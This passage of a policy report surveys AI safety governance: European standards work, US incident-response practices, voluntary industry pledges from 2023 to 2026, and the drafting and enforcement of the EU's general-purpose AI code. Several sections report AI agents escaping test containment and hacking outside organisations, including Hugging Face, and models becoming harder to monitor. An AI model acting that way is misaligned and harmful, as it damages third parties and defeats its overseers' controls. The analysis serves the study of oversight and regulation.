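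In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, a deadline the committee missed. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures that let a delayed draft go to publication without a separate final vote if it passes its enquiry. That month the committee also sent out its first draft harmonised standard, on quality management, for enquiry. But the Commission's request covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. This is one reason the EU negotiated a code of practice for those companies. The committee also could not simply copy ISO/IEC 23894, because that standard deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is about harm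 to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can prepare material for the bodies that issue international standards, though it does not normally issue them itself. In March 2025 it announced a pilot of "zero drafts", in which it collects suggestions from anyone, writes a preliminary text, and submits it to a standards organisation's normal procedure. The early topics were documenting models and datasets, and testing and evaluating AI systems. Both are useful for the evidence step in the illustration, but they would not supply its number.

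NIST also houses the government's AI standards centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A recent executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a task group in a NIST consortium gave feedback and that the work built on a May workshop.

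These practices do well on the definition step. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an agent causes a "control incident" when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so following an attacker's hidden instruction doesn't count. Near misses have a separate term. The word "significant" leaves some room for argument, but two observers with the same logs would probably agree about most cases. The decision rule is much looser. A company should assess the risks before it starts or resumes a training run and go ahead only when its leadership is satisfied, which in effect leaves the judgement with the company, as the frameworks do.

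Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced a similar plan four days earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent. The institute offered to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, because AI progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, especially as dangers now appear earlier, during development. The post followed the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, so the practices will become requirements only if someone else takes them up.

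Industry is a third source of drafts. The Frontier Model Forum wants its series of technical reports to support the development of standards for implementing frameworks, and planned reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. These contain much of the detail that a committee would otherwise have to work out, but they mainly describe the practices of the Forum's members. A committee that started from them would have a draft that the largest developers could already meet, and everyone else would have to argue for stricter requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to explore creating their own industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

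### Are consensus standards too slow?

The usual objection to turning a framework into a formal standard is that the standard would be out of date before it was published, and the dates support this. If a committee had taken up Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, it would have finished in about September 2026 at the normal pace of about three years. By then Anthropic was on the third major version of the policy.

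OpenAI provides an even better example. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that the incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone. It said it had restructured its research systems to cut them off from the live internet and was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including whenever they used tools inside the company. A standard put to a final vote in June might well have treated a sandbox as sufficient, and on a five-year cycle its first scheduled review would have come in 2031.

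Zero drafts deal with only part of the problem. A good first text could save a committee months of writing, but the comments and votes take just as long, and a better draft does not make opponents give up. The European shortcut removes a vote, as do some of ISO's lesser documents, such as the publicly available specification, which the committee can approve by a simple majority and which expires after a few years unless ISO converts it into another kind of document. These routes are faster because fewer people have to agree, which also makes it easier for whoever wrote the draft to get it approved.

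*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed a different remedy, in which government institutes supply technical expertise and bring countries together. This would help with the shortage of people who can judge a test like the one in Annex A, but it would not necessarily be quick. An international network of such institutes dates from 2024 and has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It completed its first best practice document, non-binding guidance on evaluation, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST took only five months to go from its workshop to its incident practices, but those are also voluntary and required no national votes.

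The illustration suggests that it would be better to put the parts that go out of date quickly in a separate document. The duty to hand over every test result, the rule about who benefits from uncertainty, and the independence of the assessor would have made as much sense in 2023 as in 2026. The first two would also fill gaps that the Oxford memo found, since the frameworks let companies decide how much to disclose and rarely explain how uncertainty affects their thresholds. The laboratory steps, the safeguards and perhaps the 10 points will need revision far more often. A committee could write the three lasting requirements into the standard and let a smaller expert body update the annexes every few months. The choice of that body would matter a great deal, since whoever controls Annex B could weaken the standard without a national vote.

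A faster procedure would not help where experts disagree. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues sort the open problems into those that lack scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. A committee can resolve much of the second group and auditors can help with the third, but a quick vote on the first would only produce a number that looks more certain than it is.

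The objection overlooks that a slow procedure delays weaker requirements as much as stricter ones. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026 by publishing a new version of its policy. If that commitment had been a requirement in an international standard, Anthropic would have had to persuade two-thirds of the voting countries on the committee to remove it, or stop claiming that it complied with the standard.

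## What have pledges brokered by governments achieved?

An international committee takes about three years to finish a standard. The White House accord of September 2026 took about a week, from a conversation at a state dinner to a signed text. Pledges are quick because they involve almost none of a committee's work. Officials and companies agree on a short list of promises, the companies sign it, and usually nobody is responsible for checking whether they comply. A company can decline to sign if it dislikes the text, and it faces no penalty if it signs and then does only half of what it promised.

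The five main pledges differ a good deal in who wrote them and who signed.

| Pledge | Drafted or led by | Signatories | Notable absentees | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House | 15 companies in 2023, Apple in 2024 | xAI, all Chinese developers | No signatories |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No signatories |
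| White House accord, September 2026 | Meta's chief executive, by press accounts | President Trump and 6 companies | Microsoft, Amazon | No signatories |
| Paris call, November 2026 | France | 9 governments, 9 or 10 companies | The US, China, Google, Meta | 4 organisations on one list |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation, a charity | Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Unclear | A charity ran the talks |

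The Dumfries House Principles are a borderline case, because a king and a charity brokered them, though Britain's prime minister joined the announcement.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2023 document is three pages long and contains eight commitments. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to reward people who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research social risks and to work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to keep all eight until regulations on the same issues took effect.

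When the first seven companies signed in July, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could have signed without ever building a model that the commitments covered. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so the commitments would also apply to more powerful models from companies behind the leaders.

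In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the sixteen companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

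Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. This average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and could satisfy the indicators by doing nothing, which raised such a company's overall score by as much as 13 percentage points. The eight companies that did make these models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven scored zero, none got full marks, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies also scored low on rewarding outside reports of vulnerabilities, at 34%.

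The study's main limit is that it scores public disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A company could therefore score zero despite guarding its weights well, or get the point for publishing a good policy that it ignored. The result for weights is especially hard to interpret, because secrecy can be part of good security and some signatories hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each found something they could safely disclose. The zeros for vulnerability rewards are harder to excuse, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

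The wording of the commitments also made them hard to score. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, even though they were answering yes-or-no questions from public documents. About a quarter of the scores would therefore have failed Britain's 2023 test, that observers with the same information should reach the same answer. One commitment was to "protecting children", but it didn't specify which harms. Meta got the point for partnering with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

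The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anything, because there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. Companies that signed in July averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have done so without the pledge, in order to sell the models.

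### Seoul and the spread of frameworks

The main promise in Seoul was much easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Most of the original signatories had no detailed framework at the time, so the pledge required them to do something new.

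Many companies then produced a safety framework. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, a number that had more than doubled that year. So probably no more than five or six had one when 2025 began. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

This counts companies with frameworks, whether or not they signed in Seoul. METR also found twelve frameworks in December 2025. Even if all twelve belonged to signatories, eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then still had none ten months after the deadline, and the pledge included no penalty for missing it.

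Some companies published a framework without fully keeping the promise. By METR's lenient count, four of the twelve frameworks contain no condition for halting development. The three companies that already had frameworks could meet the main requirement by keeping them, so the Seoul pledge made the most difference at companies that had none.

### Three pledges in ten weeks

The White House accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems without permission. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), citing an unnamed source, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president. As NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) retold it, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg later sent a draft to other executives,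 and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped recruit companies. If this account is right, a company brokered the pledge and the government mainly lent its authority.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

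None of the four layers involves a capability threshold, a condition for halting, or a duty to publish results. The internal layers probably add little for companies that have frameworks, because those frameworks already name who decides and who reviews. The outside auditor adds more, since frameworks such as OpenAI's leave outside evaluation to the company's discretion. But the accord does not specify how much the auditor must see, so a few weeks of reading documents might be enough to comply.

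Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its safety commitments, since Microsoft's framework is firmer on pausing than that of Nvidia, which signed.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a Semafor report that the companies and the White House's AI task force have since agreed on deadlines for all four layers of the accord. The internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027, so the people meant to check the controls should be in place a month before the controls are due. It is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a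 date, but the accord has had more follow-up than the 2023 commitments ever did.

The Paris call of 9 November had the broadest participation. About fifty people joined the talks, including the US Treasury secretary, researchers and civil society representatives, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

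It is hard to establish who endorsed the Paris call because the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio represented. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, nine companies and no civil society organisations. The call was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments, but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI and the four organisations are missing. The Canadian copy also omits verification, which the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the urgent priorities.

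Two of the promises made in Paris probably go beyond what most signatories were already doing. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would let outsiders compare companies. But they set no deadline for the repository and named no organisation to run it. Developers also committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

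Other passages are weaker than they look. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply by carrying on as before. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which has no effect in a country that has none. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

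The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, require the least of their signatories. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at a house in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential discussions, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies rejected. The ten principles include serving people and the environment, making AI safe and honest by design, and sharing its benefits and burdens fairly. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The president of the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the text but said engineers still had to put it into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The principles are very broad and prescribe almost nothing. It is hard to think of anything a signatory would have to change, or any evidence that would prove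 it had broken the pledge.

### Do pledges spread good practice or displace laws?

The case for pledges is that they can spread a practice to companies that had none, without waiting for a legislature. Seoul is good evidence for this, since the number of companies with frameworks rose from a handful to at least twelve in about a year and a half. Laws may explain part of the increase, because the EU finished its code of practice in July 2025 and California was legislating that year, but the frameworks published in February came before both. The Seoul promise also suited a pledge because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework.

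More companies produced documents, but the low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that many were poor. The White House study shows a similar pattern. All sixteen companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

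Critics say that pledges require little of companies, and the five texts mostly support this. The exceptions are the Seoul requirement, for companies without a framework, and perhaps the outside audits and the repository, if they materialise. The study of the 2023 commitments cannot show whether companies neglect the costly promises, because companies have the most reason to keep quiet about the costliest one, securing model weights.

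A more serious criticism is that pledges displace laws. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. It quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The signatories also disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

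It is hard to show that the accord displaced any particular law, because the president already opposed a law, Congress was deadlocked, and the accord's text says it may make sense to codify the four layers later. The accord probably made the absence of a law easier to defend, but it did not end the debate. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates had all published ideas for regulation. The Seoul commitments may even have helped legislators, because California later required large developers to do what many of them had already promised. A pledge can also outlast a binding rule. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the 2023 commitments.

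Wang and colleagues recommend that each signatory publish a report six months after signing on what it has done about each promise. These reports would take little work and would also help to show whether the pledge had changed the signatories' behaviour. For the White House accord, they would be due at the end of March 2027, but the companies have not promised to write them.

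## How was the European code of practice negotiated?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how companies can meet duties already set in law by the AI Act. A company that declines to sign the code still has those duties, whereas one that declines to sign a government's pledge takes on none. The duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many different tasks. All providers need a copyright policy, and most must document their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act leaves most of the details open, and about a thousand participants spent most of a year debating them.

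### The drafting procedure

Article 56 of the Act makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, responsible for having codes of practice drawn up. Akin Gump's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the article also encourages the office to seek input from companies, civil society and academics. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that a formal technical standard would have come too late, because the duties were due to start on 2 August 2025. The Act's deadline for the code was 2 May, three months earlier.

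The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the procedure. The AI Office issued an open call for participants on 30 July 2024 and began drafting two months later with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people. It set up four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. Other participants could comment in meetings or in writing but had no vote. Unlike an ISO committee, the chairs could go ahead with a draft that most participants disliked.

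| Text | Published | Opportunity to comment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Meetings the following week, and 354 written submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | In writing until 15 January 2025, and in meetings |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | In writing until 30 March 2025, and in meetings |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None |

The schedule was fast by the standards of international committees and hard on small organisations. The working groups began discussing the first draft four days after it appeared, and the comment period for the second draft included Christmas. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the third draft was due in the week of 17 February. It came about three weeks late, and participants then had 19 days to respond in writing.

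After the chairs finished the code, the Commission and the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, had to assess whether it was adequate. They approved it in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

### Access to the chairs

Companies and campaigners each complained that the other side had the advantage. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber them. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by Laura Caroli at a Washington think tank, put industry at roughly 20% of participants, including small firms that build on other companies' models. But nobody voted, so influence depended on persuading the chairs, and the model developers had more opportunities to do that.

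The chairs held dedicated workshops for model providers, which the Commission justified by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Member states met separately with the chairs through the AI Board, and a European Parliament working group heard from the chairs in December.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes how AI providers had more access to the negotiations than other organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could join only the working groups and the plenary. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where others could vote for them, and the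 AI Office would normally consider the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, but they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards.

The Commission had also said that all plenary participants would receive the minutes of the provider workshops, but the investigation's sources said this had not happened.

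Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned to invite these groups and companies that build on the models to additional workshops. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told participants at the civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

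Much of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and both groups behind the report campaign against corporate lobbying. But the Commission itself announced the provider workshops, so nobody disputes the basic inequality.

There is a reasonable case for meeting providers separately. They know which tests are feasible and what they cost. Caroli warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy and serve no purpose, because companies could refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Commission gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require. Prović, who works at the AI Office, points out that standards bodies can shut out smaller groups by charging participation fees. These arguments justify the separate meetings, but they do not explain why the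 other participants never saw the minutes or why civil society had to wait until the last round for a workshop.

A separate dispute concerned the three consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which counts Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its partners, and all the largest technology companies were paying members of the Centre. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants.

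The consultants did not write the code. According to insiders, they organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Their handling of the comments could matter a good deal, because organisations without access to the chairs depended on them, and a summary can easily omit an awkward point. However, the investigation gives no example of a biased summary. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

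### Complaints of overreach

The companies' main objection was that the code demanded more than the law. In a confidential lobbying paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft also argued that it went beyond the scope of the Act. In places they used identical wording, including in a request to make checks for large-scale illegal discrimination optional. The third draft made those checks optional. One non-profit representative said that the industry resisted the copyright rules far more than it resisted outside evaluation.

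The US government supported the companies. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Euronews (2025) reported, and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act itself.

The chairs replied mainly through the drafts. In the second draft, they tried to distinguish the Act's obligations from the measures that spelled them out. They also added a statement that outside assessment of a model before its release was not the "de facto preapproval" that providers had feared. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden".

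It is hard to say in general whether the companies were right, because the Act requires "state-of-the-art" measures without listing them, so almost any specific measure goes beyond its words. Caroli, who thought the code should be detailed, still gave one convincing example in their favor. The second draft called for providers to make sure that companies building on their models evaluated them just as rigorously, while the Act provides only for such companies to share information. She saw this as, in effect, a new obligation.

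### The last three months

After 30 March 2025, the chairs revised the text without publishing another draft. The complaints about access then became more serious, because outsiders could no longer see the changes or argue against them.

Several members of Parliament had already written to Virkkunen in March that the drafts were narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on, and had called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). On 30 June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

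The code came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline. A group of members of Parliament then complained that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute and those on assessing and reducing risk to be weakened. In a letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, they asked how this could be due process if Parliament had not been consulted on the changes while most providers "reportedly received the full text of the final draft". The letter does not prove that the providers saw the text first. If they did, the companies that the code was meant to constrain were the only participants outside government who could comment on its final wording.

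Virkkunen's statement on publication did not address this. She described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, and invited all providers to sign. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, said the final text was overly prescriptive and still went beyond the Act's scope. Brando Benifei, an MEP who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act, joined the complaint about the last-minute changes. But he also said negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won so many concessions that they had no excuse not to uphold the code.

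Some critics had given up by then, including Reporters Without Borders, which walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the minimum requirements would fall further without them, even though their presence helped the Commission present the code as a joint product.

### What signing does

The Commission and the companies both had reasons to want an agreed code. CSIS explains that if the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025, the AI Office could have set the rules itself. Companies would then have faced common rules instead of a code they could decline. But the Commission would have had to write those rules in a hurry, against American opposition. It would also have been embarrassed if companies had refused to sign the code. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. These risks to the Commission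 gave the largest companies a good deal of bargaining power over the text.

Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods would provide. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

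A company that does not sign the code has the same duties. If its model poses systemic risk, it must still evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also design its own way of documenting this and persuade the AI Office that its method is adequate. Prović expects such companies to face closer scrutiny, and regards the code as a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. The AI Office may therefore compare their methods with the code anyway.

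The code has three chapters, which companies can sign separately. All providers can use the copyright chapter and most need the transparency chapter, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters expected it to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any time. The Act's initial test for systemic risk, based on the amount of computation used in training, would have covered about 33 models in July 2025.

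### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. Many of the others are small European firms, which probably have no model with systemic risk, so signing the safety chapter committed them to little. The number of signatories therefore overstates how many companies accepted new safety obligations. The list does include most of the leading American developers, which matters more than the total.

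xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its partial signature avoided the copyright rules that technology companies had resisted most strongly during the drafting, while accepting the chapter that concerns severe risks.

Meta is not on the list of signatories, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) still described it as a non-signatory a year later. Its top lobbyist had said during the drafting that the company would not sign without significant changes, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and would harm innovation. The concessions in the later drafts were evidently not enough. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Apple are also missing, although Apple was reportedly invited to the provider workshops.

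### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026 for new models and will extend on 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before the duties began (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrections, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers cover providers wherever they are based. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing its requests or misleading it (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

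The Commission announced a team of 38 people for this work (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

The first formal requests for information went out within the month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he found the office's approach before August very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of highly advanced models about security, outside evaluation,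 and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

Some leading developers did not receive the safety questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company that cooperates with the Commission can therefore avoid a formal request, whether or not it has signed the code.

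The more difficult case concerns AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three organisations. Both companies had briefed the Commission before its powers began, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions, which Virkkunen described to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

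According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies signed the code, but whether the Act covers what happened is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models on the market, not to models under test. In a reply quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

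This position is awkward because a company can do most to prevent an escape before it happens, when by this account the rules do not yet apply. The Commission could avoid this problem by relying on Article 55, which also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. If the lawyers are right, the code will probably not help the Commission either, since a company signs it to show compliance with the Act, not to extend the Act's reach.

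By early December 2026 the Commission had fined neither company. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that it had received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Some press reports prematurely called the October requests an investigation.

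The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge the EU in an open letter to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also argue that the EU needs the means to check companies' claims about matters such as test results and computing power, because the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press supports this argument.

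The code has not changed since July 2025. When it came out, Prović argued that it would become obsolete unless the AI Office had a formal way to update the technical provisions on a regular schedule. The European Commission still offers companies the original text to sign and gives no date for a revision.

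## Did the European negotiation raise or lower the requirements?

The negotiation both raised and lowered the requirements. Between the first draft and the final text, the requirements became more specific, and the rule on when a company must stop became much firmer. But the chairs removed nearly every number and benchmark that would have set how much a company had to do, and shortened the list of risks that every company must assess.

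Whether the negotiation raised or lowered the requirements depends largely on which draft one starts from. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) called their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* "light in detail" and left dozens of questions open, so almost anything later looks strict beside it. Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is a better baseline because it contains numbers and because the chairs explained in boxes what they had changed and often whose objections they were answering. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. In July, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) settled the final wording in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*.

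| Requirement | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Six listed risks | Five, plus others that companies "commit to considering" | Four, others optional | Four, plus any others the company identifies in five areas | Scope down, then partly restored |
| External evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Needed if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Needed unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Model tests needed unless the model is similarly safe or no evaluator is available | Prescriptiveness up, scope down |
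| Accepting risk | Conditions for stopping, with a cost-benefit exception | Risk kept "below an unacceptable level" | Company's criteria "inform the decision" | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Prescriptiveness up |
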